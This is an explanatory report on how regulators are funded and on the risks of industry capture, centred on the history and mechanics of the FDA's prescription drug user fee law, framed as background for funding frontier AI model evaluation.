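# User fees and industry funding of regulators: lasting support, weakened independence, and frontier AI evaluation

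## How regulators are paid for, and what durability and capture mean

Regulators pay for inspectors, scientists and lawyers with money from taxpayers, the companies they oversee, or both. US agencies have collected fees since the country's founding, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Some single fees bring in more than $1 billion a year, according to *Federal User Fees* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The best-known American case is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which since 1992 has charged drug companies for reviewing their products.

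People argue that industry funding gives an agency lasting support, because companies that pay for its work come to want the work done. They also argue that it weakens the agency's independence, because an agency that depends on an industry's money will hesitate to displease that industry. Both claims bear on frontier model evaluation, a newer kind of oversight which tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their developers' safeguards, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Funding for this work is in question because the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has relied on public money that a later Congress or president can cut, and the obvious alternative funders are the developers whose models it tests.

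### Four ways to pay for a regulator

An *appropriation* is money that a legislature grants an agency from general taxation, usually each year. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices US derivatives markets, relies on appropriations. Most other federal financial regulators draw on fees or other revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators*.

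A *user fee* is a charge that a company pays an agency for a service or a decision. For instance, a firm that wants to sell a new pesticide pays the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its application. An *assessment* uses a formula to divide an agency's costs among all the firms it oversees, whether or not they ask for anything. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, bills each of them twice a year, and banks with more assets pay more. *Dues* are payments that firms make to a private body that works under government supervision. American brokerage firms pay the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

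Official documents often call all of these "fees", which hides some large differences.

| Source of money | Who sets the amount? | Who controls the spending? | Can a company avoid paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The legislature | The legislature, usually year by year | It owes nothing beyond its ordinary taxes |
| User fee | The legislature by statute, or the agency by regulation | The agency, if the law lets it keep and spend the money; otherwise the legislature | Yes, by not applying, though it may then have no right to sell its product |
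| Assessment | The legislature, the agency, or both | As for a user fee | Only by leaving the industry or moving to another regulator |
| Dues to a private body | The private body, under government review | The private body | By resigning, unless the law makes membership a condition of doing business |

Congress decides how much control over fees to keep. It writes the price of a pesticide review into the statute, but it lets the OCC set both the total it collects and each bank's share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fell between the two when GAO reviewed it in 2015. Congress required the commission to recover about 90 percent of its appropriation from the industry, and the commission worked out who owed what. (Setting charges to cover an agency's costs is called *cost recovery*.) The commission charged an hourly rate for licensing and inspection and an annual fee for its other regulatory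 costs. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) treats such choices as a tradeoff between congressional control and agency flexibility. The more narrowly Congress limits what a fee may pay for, the harder it is for the agency to move money when needs change.

How an agency collects fees also depends on whether companies can avoid paying them. The EPA can withhold an engine maker's certificate until the company pays. An agency that bills a whole industry at regular intervals often has no service to withhold, so it has to check its own bills or inspect the payers' records. Regular billing does bring steadier income. FDA officials told GAO that their annual charges produced more predictable revenue than their application fees did.

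### Fee, tax and the power to spend

Under the US Constitution, Congress levies taxes, and an agency can charge companies only if a law allows it. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 gave federal agencies a general power to charge for a service, licence or similar thing of value, so that fees would cover the cost of such work as far as possible.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited that power in *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had calculated that regulating cable systems cost it $1,145,400 a year, and it set an annual charge of 30 cents per subscriber to raise almost exactly that sum. The Court sent the charge back, reasoning that a fee goes with a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence, that brings the applicant a benefit other people do not share. Part of the FCC's spending on cable oversight protected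 the public, and the 1952 Act gave the agency no power to bill cable companies for that part. In a companion case about annual charges on natural gas companies, the Court added that a fee requires an application or a specific beneficial service, so industry-wide charges fell outside the Act.

Congress can still authorise such charges by passing a law. It did so for pipelines, directing the Secretary of Transportation to charge operators each year according to usage, so that the charges would cover the cost of the federal safety programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner, Secretary of Transportation v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989) upheld that law because Congress had given the Secretary adequate standards to follow. In June 2025, ruling on the charges that pay for universal telephone service, the Court again declined to create a stricter rule for laws that raise money, and it did not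 require Congress to set a maximum sum. The telephone scheme also involves a private company, and it survived partly because the FCC used the company only for non-binding advice and kept every decision for itself, according to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). So an agency can rely on the 1952 Act to charge for a review that a company requests, but it needs a new statute to levy an assessment on a whole industry.

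An agency's authority to charge fees is separate from its authority to spend them. Money that an agency collects under the 1952 Act alone goes to the Treasury, and the agency cannot spend it until Congress appropriates it (Saturno 2022, *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*). Other statutes let an agency keep what it collects, as either offsetting collections or offsetting receipts. *Offsetting collections* go into the agency's own account, and it can spend them without another vote. *Offsetting receipts* are recorded as reducing the government's total spending, but the agency still needs an appropriation to use them.

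An industry can cover an agency's whole cost and still leave its budget as exposed to Congress's yearly vote as before. At the end of fiscal year 2014, the SEC had a balance of $6.6 billion that it could not spend, left over from years in which it collected more than Congress appropriated to it. The EPA had charged engine makers to certify their engines, and the fund that held those charges and some other money had reached $370 million. Congress had never appropriated any of it for the certification programme, and paid for that work through ordinary appropriations instead. By contrast, under the statute that governs the OCC's assessments, the assessments are not government funds.

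A few fee laws also contain a *trigger*, which lets the agency collect or keep its fees only if public funding stays above a set floor. The FDA's drug fees and the EPA's pesticide fees both had one in 2015. Congress can override a trigger, though. GAO notes that lawmakers have at times let the EPA collect its pesticide fees even when funding was below the floor, as they did for 2014.

### Durability

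*Durability* here means an agency's ability to keep its money, staff and functions when governments and majorities change. It is partly legal and partly political. An agency that can spend the fees it collects does not need a new vote on its funding every year, and it may be able to build a reserve, as the OCC has. But a legislature can rewrite a fee law, so the legal protection lasts only while it has enough political support.

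The usual theory of the political part is *policy feedback*, the idea that policies reshape the politics around them. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviews the arguments for it. A new programme gives people resources and incentives and changes how they understand their interests. Many programmes create what he calls "spoils", benefits that give recipients a strong reason to organise to defend the programme. His example, which he takes from the political scientist Theda Skocpol, is the pension for American Civil War veterans. Veterans organised after Congress had made the first pensions more generous, and then demanded more.

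By this reasoning, a pesticide maker that pays a fee for a quicker decision will object if Congress sharply cuts the office that makes the decision. The prediction is weaker for assessments. Banks benefit from them, chiefly through public confidence in the financial system, but each bank would get most of that benefit even if it didn't pay. A firm that sees no benefit from paying has a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator.

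Policies can also create opponents. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel on the regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which covered many industries at once. Executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers or grocers discovered a common interest, and they built or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable to pursue it. Pierson's cases were illustrations, and he acknowledged that nobody could say how common such effects were or when to expect them. That beneficiaries will defend a fee-funded agency is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs checking case by case.

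When a programme depends on something that a group controls, such as information, skilled staff or money, the group becomes better able to turn its preferences into policy. Industry funding that helps a programme last can therefore also make it easier for the industry to capture.

### Capture

The modern idea of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that an industry typically acquires regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His standard examples were truck weight limits and occupational licences, which keep competitors out.

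Stigler also proposed a method: look at who gains from a regulation, and infer its true purpose from that. The trouble is that every regulation moves money around, so somebody always gains, and a researcher who goes looking for winners will find them whether or not they had any hand in the rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a stricter definition. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

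- state what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that standard and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring the move about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases. They doubt that even the usual American example, the old board that controlled entry into the airline business, fully meets it. The standard still suits the study of fees, because a company that pays its regulator has a motive to influence it almost by definition, and that motive therefore can't serve as evidence of capture.

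A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell an engine, and the public gets cleaner air because the agency checks emissions first. If the EPA hired more engineers and halved the waiting time while running the same tests to the same limits, manufacturers would gain a great deal, but no dirtier engines would reach the road. This would not be capture, even if manufacturers had lobbied hard for the change. If manufacturers instead persuaded the agency to skip a test to save time, and engines that would have failed it went on sale, all three elements of capture would be present. If the agency skipped the test through its own misjudgement, the regulation would fail just as badly, but without capture.

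The skipped test is a case of what Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. Stigler worried instead about rules that protect established firms from newcomers. Fees could in principle serve either purpose. A flat fee, for example, is easier for a large company to bear than for a small one. Eight of the ten fees GAO examined made some allowance for small payers.

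Capture also comes in degrees. When capture is weak, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. When capture is strong, the public would be better off if the regime were scrapped or replaced. Even if fees cause some weak capture, they may still be justified, because without them the agency might have too little money to do its work.

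### Three routes from fees to capture

The first route is *bargained goals*, where those who pay negotiate what the agency does and how fast. The FDA's drug fees come up for renewal every five years, with new negotiated performance goals each time. If this route matters, the agency's effort should drift towards what the goals measure, such as review times, and away from other work, and mistakes should cluster around deadlines. The route doesn't require special favours for individual payers, since the bargain covers the whole industry. GAO considers it important that fee reviews allow input from the general public as well as from payers, and notes that involving both can help avoid the appearance of undue influence.

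With *income dependence*, the agency's revenue depends on its decisions or on whether a payer stays under its authority. The agency is predicted to be lenient, especially towards the largest payers and firms that can move to another regulator. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that choose their legal form to get the least rigorous regulator. The effect should shrink or vanish where the charge is the same whatever the agency decides and the firm can't move. For example, an application fee that is due on rejection as well as approval gives the agency much less reason to approve.

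The remaining route is the *threat of withdrawal*. Payers can withhold money or access, or press the legislature to cut either. Carpenter and Moss describe models of this kind, in which a regulator would like to serve the public but backs off because it fears political or legal retaliation. One would expect such an agency to become more lenient after a payer complains to Congress, and to be more lenient with companies that can withdraw than with those that cannot. This influence is hard to observe because payers don't have to carry out a threat that works. An agency funded by appropriations also faces threats through the legislature, so evidence that agencies back off counts against fees only if fee-funded agencies do so more often.

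## How the Prescription Drug User Fee Act works

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must apply to the FDA with its evidence and wait for a decision. In the late 1980s the median wait was 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). Patients could not get the drug in the meantime, and the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost the manufacturer $10 million. The agency attributed the delay to a shortage of scientists. Congress had not given it enough money to hire more.

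Poor management made the delays worse. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history by Woodcock and Junod on the FDA's website, describes applications that waited years for a reviewer and then sat untouched again while one group waited for another. Because companies expected a long wait, they submitted unfinished applications, some with blank pages for the results of studies still under way. Such an application could easily take six or seven years.

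### Why the FDA and the industry both refused fees

The White House budget office first asked the FDA to consider fees in the 1950s. Officials replied that Congress had passed the drug laws to protect consumers, and that the benefit to companies was secondary. The budget office tried again in the 1960s, and at one point considered cutting the FDA's appropriation by the amount it thought fees should bring in, about a third of the agency's budget. John Gardner, whose department then included the FDA, answered that such charges would amount to a regressive tax on food and drugs.

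The FDA had written down most of the case against the Act nine years before Congress passed it. In August 1983 its staff finished their most detailed study of user fees, and the agency rejected the idea again. The staff warned that a fund filled by charges would leave the agency "very dependent on the collection of these user charges for its very existence". They expected companies to have more influence over drug review once those companies paid for much of it. They also asked whether the public would see a conflict of interest behind every controversial decision.

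From 1985, the Reagan administration regularly included fees in the FDA's proposed budget to replace part of its appropriation. Congress refused and restored the money, but more than once it did so late enough that the agency warned its staff of possible layoffs. The FDA also proposed a charge on drug applications in 1985, in what Frank Young, then its commissioner, later called "a moment of desperation". Drug companies called the charge a tax on innovation. Their trade body, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, objected in particular that the money would go toward the federal debt, so its members would pay for faster reviews without getting them.

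The Congressional Research Service describes this history differently, saying that the FDA had wanted fees for more than 20 years and that industry generally opposed them. That is hard to reconcile with the letters and reports that Woodcock and Junod cite, which show the agency repeatedly rejecting fees until it was desperate for funding.

### The bargain of 1992

Gerald Mossinghoff, the association's president, broke the deadlock. He had come from the Patent Office, which paid for itself entirely out of application fees, and he thought an underfunded FDA was bad for drug companies too. The association offered to support a fee law on four conditions:

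- the fees had to come on top of the FDA's existing appropriation;
- the FDA had to spend them only on reviewing drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines);
- they had to be reasonable;
- they had to form part of a long-term commitment, by the FDA and Congress, to change how reviews worked.

The first standard application fee, about $100,000, was easy for manufacturers to accept. By the FDA's estimate of what delays cost, a manufacturer would recover the fee if the agency decided on its application one day sooner.

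Opinion in Congress had also changed. Senator Edward Kennedy had opposed fees because he feared the FDA would become beholden to the industry. But AIDS activists had made it obvious how much people suffered when reviews were slow, and Kennedy came to see delay as a harm in itself.

The drug companies that would pay the fees insisted on measurable goals, but they did not simply dictate them. Both sides quickly agreed that by 1997, after five years, the FDA would review 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months. The limit was six months for priority applications, which cover drugs that offer a significant improvement over existing ones. The two sides disagreed about the years in between. FDA negotiators refused to name interim goals until they had consulted their own reviewers, and they would not agree to hold individual reviewers accountable. They also set the first year's goal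 so low that the agency had already met it the year before, and no one on the company side had asked about the baseline.

### What a review goal requires

A review goal commits the FDA to act on an application by a certain date, and either approval or refusal meets the goal. Today the FDA refuses by sending a *complete response letter*, which describes the problems preventing approval. Woodcock and Junod report that FDA officials thought the distinction between acting on an application and approving it was critical to a credible review.

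If the FDA misses the date, the application stays open and the drug stays off the market. Some other approval systems treat a missed deadline as permission, and in 1983 the agency's medical device officials described reviews of their own that worked this way. An understaffed agency lets products through under such a rule, but under the drug goals it only keeps companies waiting.

The goals are set out in letters rather than in the statute. The 1992 Act referred to two letters in which the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, had described them to the chairmen of the responsible committees. Later versions of the Act also rely on a letter, now called the *commitment letter*. The pressure to meet a goal is mostly political, because the agency reports to Congress each year on its performance and has to deal with the same companies at the next renewal.

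### Two fees and a yearly target

The original Act raised equal shares of revenue from three fees, charged on applications, factories and products already on the market. The current version has two fees and relies even more on annual payments, which provide steadier revenue.

The *application fee* supplies 20 percent of the target revenue. A company owes the full fee if its application needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half if it does not. The company pays on submission, so the fee does not depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. If the FDA turns the drug down, the company can generally resubmit the application without paying again.

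The *program fee* supplies the other 80 percent. Companies pay it every year for each approved prescription product, which makes it closer to an assessment than to a user fee. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per approved application.

Many applicants pay nothing. The law exempts most drugs for rare diseases ("orphan" drugs), and the FDA can waive the fee for a small business's first application. Based on figures in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, such exceptions covered about 43 percent of applications in fiscal year 2025, counting two half-fee applications as one.

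The FDA sets both fees by working backwards from a revenue target. It published the full sum for fiscal year 2026 in *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025):

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | $1,434,377,467 |
| Inflation, at 5.0313 percent | + $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | + $4,000,000 |
| Growth in workload | $0 |
| New posts to carry out the commitment letter | + $4,864,860 |
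| Topping up the reserve | $0 |
| Other costs of carrying out the letter | + $40,627,674 |
| **Revenue target, rounded** | **$1,556,038,000** |

The reserve line was zero because the FDA expected to start the year with enough fee money for about ten weeks of work. The law requires enough for at least ten weeks and makes the agency lower its fees if it holds enough for more than fourteen.

Application fees had to raise one fifth of the target, or $311,207,600. Companies had paid for an average of 66.469 full applications a year over the previous ten years, and dividing $311,207,600 by that average gave a fee of $4,682,003 per full application. Program fees had to raise the remaining $1,244,830,400. The FDA expected companies to pay for 2,815 products, so the program fee was $442,213 per product.

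The rates for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, are slightly lower. The fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753, and the program fee for a marketed product is $416,857, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. A company that submits one such application and already sells one product in a single strength will pay $5,017,610 for the year. If it sold that product in three strengths, it would owe three program fees, for a total of about $5.85 million.

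Base revenue for 2027 is $1,515,410,160, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. This equals the 2026 total before the last line of the table. Most of what the FDA adds in one year, including money for new staff, therefore becomes part of the next year's base.

This method also weakens one possible link between fees and leniency. Each newly approved product owes a fee every year, but more approvals don't raise the FDA's planned fee revenue, because the agency sets the target first and then divides it among the expected payers. An additional product slightly lowers the program fee for each product.

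Fee income still varies around the target. In 2024 application fees were 25 percent below the estimate and program fees were 6 percent above, but the total was off by about 0.1 percent. In 2025 the total fell 4 percent short. The FDA pools the fees, so a company's payment does not specifically fund the review of its own drug.

### Three legal conditions

The industry's first demand in 1992 was that fees add to public money rather than replace it, and Congress wrote this into the law. Each year, before the FDA can collect and spend the fees, it must meet two conditions, known as triggers, and get permission from Congress.

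The first trigger requires the FDA's agency-wide appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, to at least match its 1997 level after adjusting for inflation. For 2025 the minimum was $1.59 billion, and the FDA had $3.52 billion. The second trigger requires the agency to spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, also adjusted for inflation. The minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

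Both floors were low enough that Congress could have cut the general appropriation by more than half, and the FDA could have cut its spending of public money on drug review by more than a quarter, without stopping the fees. The floors guard against a collapse in public funding, but they do much less to stop fees from gradually becoming a larger share of the total, since they protect only what taxpayers paid in 1997.

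In 2007 Congress also added a "reverse trigger", which would cut the industry's fees by up to $65 million if appropriations rose above their 2008 level.

The remaining condition is that Congress must name the amount of the fees in each year's appropriations act. The FDA still holds $78.9 million that it collected before 2010 beyond the amounts Congress had named, and it cannot spend any of it. Congress has since changed the wording of its appropriations acts so that the FDA can use any later surplus. Even so, companies do not owe their program fees until that year's appropriations act has passed.

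### How much of the FDA the fees pay for

In fiscal year 2025 the FDA spent $1.76 billion on reviewing human drugs. Fees covered $1.36 billion of that, or 77 percent, up from 74 percent in 2021, and appropriations covered the rest. The money supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. Fee collections in fiscal year 2025 were more than four times the total for the Act's first five years, before adjusting for inflation.

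Fees make up a smaller part of the whole agency's budget, because the FDA also oversees food, cosmetics and other products that bring in little or no fee income. For 2026, RAPS lists base fee revenue that comes to about $2.5 billion in total from brand-name drugs, generic drugs, biosimilars (close copies of biologics), medical devices and non-prescription drugs. Combining this with the 2025 appropriation of $3.5 billion gives a rough estimate of the fee share, a little over 40 percent. Adding tobacco and animal drug fees would bring the share closer to half.

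People often confuse these percentages. The 77 percent matters more for independence because it applies to the staff who decide whether a company's drug may go on sale.

### Renewal every five years

The current version of the Act, the seventh, is known as PDUFA VII and expires in September 2027. If Congress passed nothing by then, the FDA could not go on collecting. Each renewal follows roughly the same course:

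1. The FDA holds a public meeting and invites patient and consumer groups to a series of consultation meetings.
2. FDA officials and representatives of the drug industry negotiate the commitment letter and the changes they want in the fee law.
3. The health department and the White House budget office clear the agreement.
4. The FDA publishes the proposed letter, takes written comments and holds another public meeting.
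5. The administration sends the package to Congress. In 2022 it contained the proposed text of the law, the goals, the reasons for each change and a summary of public comments, according to the Congressional Record (2022).
6. Congress votes on the law, and the president signs it.

The president signed the 2022 renewal on 30 September, the last day of the previous version.

Members of Congress can amend the bill, but they get it only after the FDA and the industry have settled the terms. When it renewed the act in 2002, Congress required the FDA to meet public groups as well as companies before each renewal. The 2007 renewal required the agency to tell the public more about the negotiations.

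Renewals have also widened what the fees pay for. At first the FDA could use them only to review applications it had received. In 1997 Congress let the agency also spend them on advising companies from the first human tests onwards. In 2002 Congress added safety monitoring for up to three years after approval, and in 2007 it removed the three-year limit and added $225 million over five years for drug safety. These changes gave more of the FDA's work on drugs steady funding, but they also gave the industry a say in the goals for more of that work.

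### The eighth version

The FDA began work on PDUFA VIII, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032, with a public meeting on 14 July 2025. Negotiations with the industry started on 4 November. The industry side included the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association for biotechnology companies, and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the successor to Mossinghoff's association.

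The FDA and industry negotiated in six groups: a steering committee and groups for finance, review before approval, safety after approval, manufacturing and non-prescription drugs. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026. Over the same nine weeks, the FDA held two consultation meetings with patient and consumer groups, followed by a third on 9 January. Talks with industry continued after that, so the final number of sessions was higher. The seventh consultation meeting, on 20 May 2026, lasted half an hour and confirmed that the negotiations were over.

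The raw count slightly overstates the gap, because the industry sessions were working groups that often met several times a week on narrow topics. The difference in what each group could do at its meetings matters more. Companies bargained over the wording and the money. Twelve of the 57 sessions were about finance, and their agendas included the triggers and the size of the reserve. The only financial item in the three listed consultation meetings was the treatment of orphan drugs.

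Patient and consumer groups first heard an overview of the proposed agreement in April. They raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA's (2026) meeting summary. In May they asked whether the agency would publish its proposed changes to the law along with the letter. Officials agreed to consider doing so but noted that it would depart from past practice, according to the FDA's (2026) summary of that meeting. These talks plainly illustrate the bargained-goals route. They were lopsided, but that does not by itself show that the outcome hurt the public.

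The FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August 2026. It keeps the existing review timelines and measures, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026). Most of what is new concerns how companies and reviewers deal with each other along the way, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) goes through the details:

- **Factory problems.** Faults at a manufacturing site can sink an application for an otherwise acceptable drug. Companies could meet the FDA about their factories three to six months before they apply, and again after an inspection has found faults. The FDA could then extend its deadline once, by three months, to let the company fix them.
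- **Trial plans.** Companies could mark the plan for a decisive trial as a "pivotal protocol", and the FDA would give priority to questions they need answered before the trial starts.
- **Meetings.** A company that asks to meet in person for certain kinds of advice would have to explain why. If the FDA chose to answer in writing instead, it would have to give a specific reason.
- **Outside assessment.** A third party would study why applications fail or run late on their first review, and recommend ways to avoid it.
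- **Safety.** The FDA would keep investing in Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of drugs already in use. It would also keep a goal of responding within 90 days to 90 percent of companies' plans for assessing their risk-control programmes.

Several of these changes would help companies get a first-time approval. They would not necessarily lower the standard a drug has to meet, and the three-month extension gives reviewers an alternative to a quick refusal. But the letter seems mainly to reflect applicants' frustrations with the FDA.

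Only Congress can change the fees themselves, so those changes are not in the letter. The administration would limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. It would also charge half a fee when a company first seeks to extend an exempt orphan drug to a more common disease.

The most contested change was an "America First" proposal to use the fees to bring early drug trials to the United States. The FDA first wanted to penalise companies that ran their first human trials abroad. The steering committee discussed the idea within days of the start of talks. In April, *PDUFA VIII* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported on minutes in which it was still one of the committee's two major issues. By August the proposal had changed from a penalty to a discount. A company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from at least one phase 1 trial, the first stage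 of human testing, that was anchored in the United States and began after 1 October 2027.

The switch may matter less than it appears to. Application fees must still raise a fifth of the target, so if some companies pay less, others must pay more. If half of all applications had qualified in 2026, and the FDA had allowed for this when it set the rate, the full fee would have been about $6.24 million instead of $4.68 million, and the discounted fee would have been $3.12 million. Unless Congress also changes the formula, companies that test abroad will end up paying for much of the discount.

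The FDA and industry negotiators presented their proposals together at a public meeting on 16 September 2026, and written comments were due by 16 October. Congress has until the end of September 2027 to pass the law.

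## Whether user fees protected the FDA's budget

Congress has renewed the drug fee law six times. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), credits it with more than 30 years of stability in drug review. The argument that fees protect the FDA's budget has four premises:

1. Drug companies need a decision that only the FDA can give.
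2. A late decision costs them more than the fee.
3. Because of the triggers, a deep cut in public money would also stop the fees, so companies have a reason to oppose it.
4. The law expires every five years, which forces Congress to act.

American law gives companies no other route to the market, so they need the FDA's decision. Delay also still costs them more than the fee. The FDA estimated in the late 1980s that delay cost a company $10 million a month. At that rate, two weeks of delay would cost about as much as the 2027 application fee, even without adjusting for nearly 40 years of inflation. The comparison is weaker for the annual program fees, which bring in four fifths of the fee revenue. A company with drugs on sale and nothing under review pays them but gains little from quick decisions. The premises about the triggers and the expiry date are less certain, and budget fights since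 2013 have tested them.

### The automatic cuts of 2013

In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut federal spending automatically if the parties could not agree on savings. They did not agree, and the cuts, known as the sequester, took effect in March 2013. The White House budget office decided that the cuts applied to company fees as well as public money. The FDA expected to lose $126 million of public money and $83 million of fees that year, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Will Congress Provide Sequester Flexibility*.

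Companies still had to pay their user fees in full during the 2013 sequester. Neither the FDA nor the Treasury could spend the withheld share, so withholding it did not reduce the national debt. Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, told Congress that the money was "going into a bank so to speak". She expected the agency to fall behind on the goals it had negotiated with industry. The agency avoided furloughs but could not hire as many people as it wanted, according to Roll Call's *Sequester Withholding of FDA User Fees Irks Industry* (2013).

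AdvaMed, the trade body for the device makers that pay the fees, quickly called for Congress to correct the law, although the cuts made only about $2.9 million in device fees unavailable. In July, a House member introduced a bill to exempt FDA fees from such cuts, and 47 Republicans and 40 Democrats cosponsored it, according to ProPublica's *H.R.2725* (2013). Five senators introduced their own version with the support of industry associations, according to CenterWatch's *Industry associations support FDA Safety Over Sequestration Act* (2013). The House bill never got past its introduction. In November, a group of House members wrote to the budget negotiators to seek the exemption again, arguing that fee-funded work does not add to the deficit, according to Gaffney's *Lawmakers* (2013).

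In January 2014, Congress released about $85 million of the sequestered user fees in a spending bill that also raised the FDA's appropriation by $91 million, to $2.55 billion (The Gray Sheet, *Congress Passes $91 Million Boost For FDA*). The drug companies' association thanked both parties (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA to Get Access to New Funding, Sequestered User Fees*).

As the durability argument predicts, companies wanted the FDA to do the work and lobbied for the money to pay for it. But the fees had been no safer from the original cut than tax money was, and the FDA waited ten months to get them back. Lobbying over fees also can't explain the whole recovery, since the bill funded the entire government and more than restored the FDA's tax money.

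### The attempt to replace public money with fees

The Trump administration's budget outline of March 2017 proposed raising medical product fees to more than $2 billion, about $1 billion above their level at the time. Karst (2017), in *For the Love of Money*, reported that fees would replace public money for reviewing products before sale. The full budget for fiscal year 2018, published in May, proposed cutting the FDA's appropriation by $854 million and adding $866 million in fees, according to FDAnews' *Trump Proposes “Recalibration” of FDA Budget with $854 Million in Cuts*.

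Tom Price, the health secretary, wrote to the Senate asking for review programmes funded entirely by fees, "with no funding triggers that require budget authority financing" (quoted in Brennan, 2017, *HHS Secretary Pushes to Cut FDA Appropriations, Replace With More Industry Fees*). One trigger, a minimum for the FDA's total appropriation, would probably not have blocked the plan, because the proposed cut would have left about $1.9 billion and even in 2025 the minimum was only $1.59 billion. The obstacle was the other trigger, which requires the FDA to keep spending public money on drug review itself.

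Congress rejected the administration's proposal. Lamar Alexander, the Republican who chaired the Senate health committee, said it was "way too late" to change agreements the FDA and industry had already negotiated, but that the administration could raise the idea next time. Members of both parties agreed at hearings that industry should not fund the FDA entirely, according to *White House Doubles Down on Call to Fund FDA Entirely* (Brennan, 2017). *Senate Appropriations Bill Maintains FDA Funding for 2018* (Mezher, 2017) reported that both chambers' spending bills kept the appropriation at $2.8 billion, $1 million more than the year before. The Senate passed the renewal on 3 August by 94 votes to 1, according to Citeline's *Implementing User Fees Should Be Lighter Lift For FDA This Time Around*.

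The five-year cycle helped here because it gave lawmakers a finished deal to defend. But fees had also made the cut easier to propose, because the White House could hardly have presented the loss of $854 million as a change in who pays if industry had not already been paying. The FDA's new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, repeated the proposal in the agency's own budget request, according to *Trump’s 2018 Budget Seeks Last-Minute Renegotiation of FDA User Fee Deals* (Brennan, 2017).

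### Renewals close to the deadline

The 2017 renewal also had a timing problem. Agencies usually have to give staff 60 days' notice of layoffs, and the existing law was due to expire on 30 September, so notices had to go out by 1 August. Alexander warned that more than 5,000 FDA employees would receive one, according to RAPS (2017). Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told a House committee that work would slow dramatically as the date approached. She said most of the people at risk were doctors and scientists whom the agency would struggle to replace (RAPS, *Woodcock, Industry Groups Tell House E&C Committee*). On 24 July Gottlieb told staff that he would hold the notices back until the law had expired (Mezher 2017, *Gottlieb*). The Senate voted on the renewal ten days later.

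In 2022 Congress came closer to missing the deadline. Democrats and Republicans had negotiated several additions to the renewal, including new rules for diagnostic tests, dietary supplements and cosmetics. In July Senator Richard Burr, the senior Republican on the health committee, proposed a bill without them. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, warned staff that layoff letters might go out. Democrats eventually dropped the additions, and Congress attached the renewal to a stopgap bill that kept the government open. The Senate passed it by 72 votes to 25 on 29 September, and the House passed it by 230 to 201 the next day, hours before the fee law expired (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Sigh of relief as Congress reauthorizes user fee agreements*).

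In that stopgap bill, Congress renewed the main fee programmes for five years but extended certain other FDA provisions for only eleven weeks, until 16 December, according to Ropes & Gray's *Congress Enacts Clean Reauthorization of FDA User Fees* (2022). Grants for research on orphan drugs were among those given the short extension. The work that companies paid for was therefore protected for much longer than work that depended on Congress alone.

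The delay still forced the FDA to draw on its reserves at the start of the new fiscal year and plead with companies to pay their program fees as soon as possible, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. Most of the money had arrived by 10 November.

An expiry date pushes Congress to act, though not always in time. The first fee law expired at the end of September 1997, and its renewal did not become law until 21 November. A deadline also lets people who want something else from Congress hold up the renewal to get it. In 2017 Senator Ron Johnson threatened to block the renewal unless it included a law on access to experimental drugs. In 2022 the Democrats' additions to the renewal bill caused problems.

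### What reserves can do in a shutdown

When Congress passes no appropriations act, the FDA can keep spending fees it collected in earlier years. It cannot charge new fees, because each year's act has to specify the amount, and it cannot accept an application that requires a fee until the company pays. During a shutdown, the agency can therefore continue work on applications it already has until the earlier fees run out, but new applications that require a fee have to wait.

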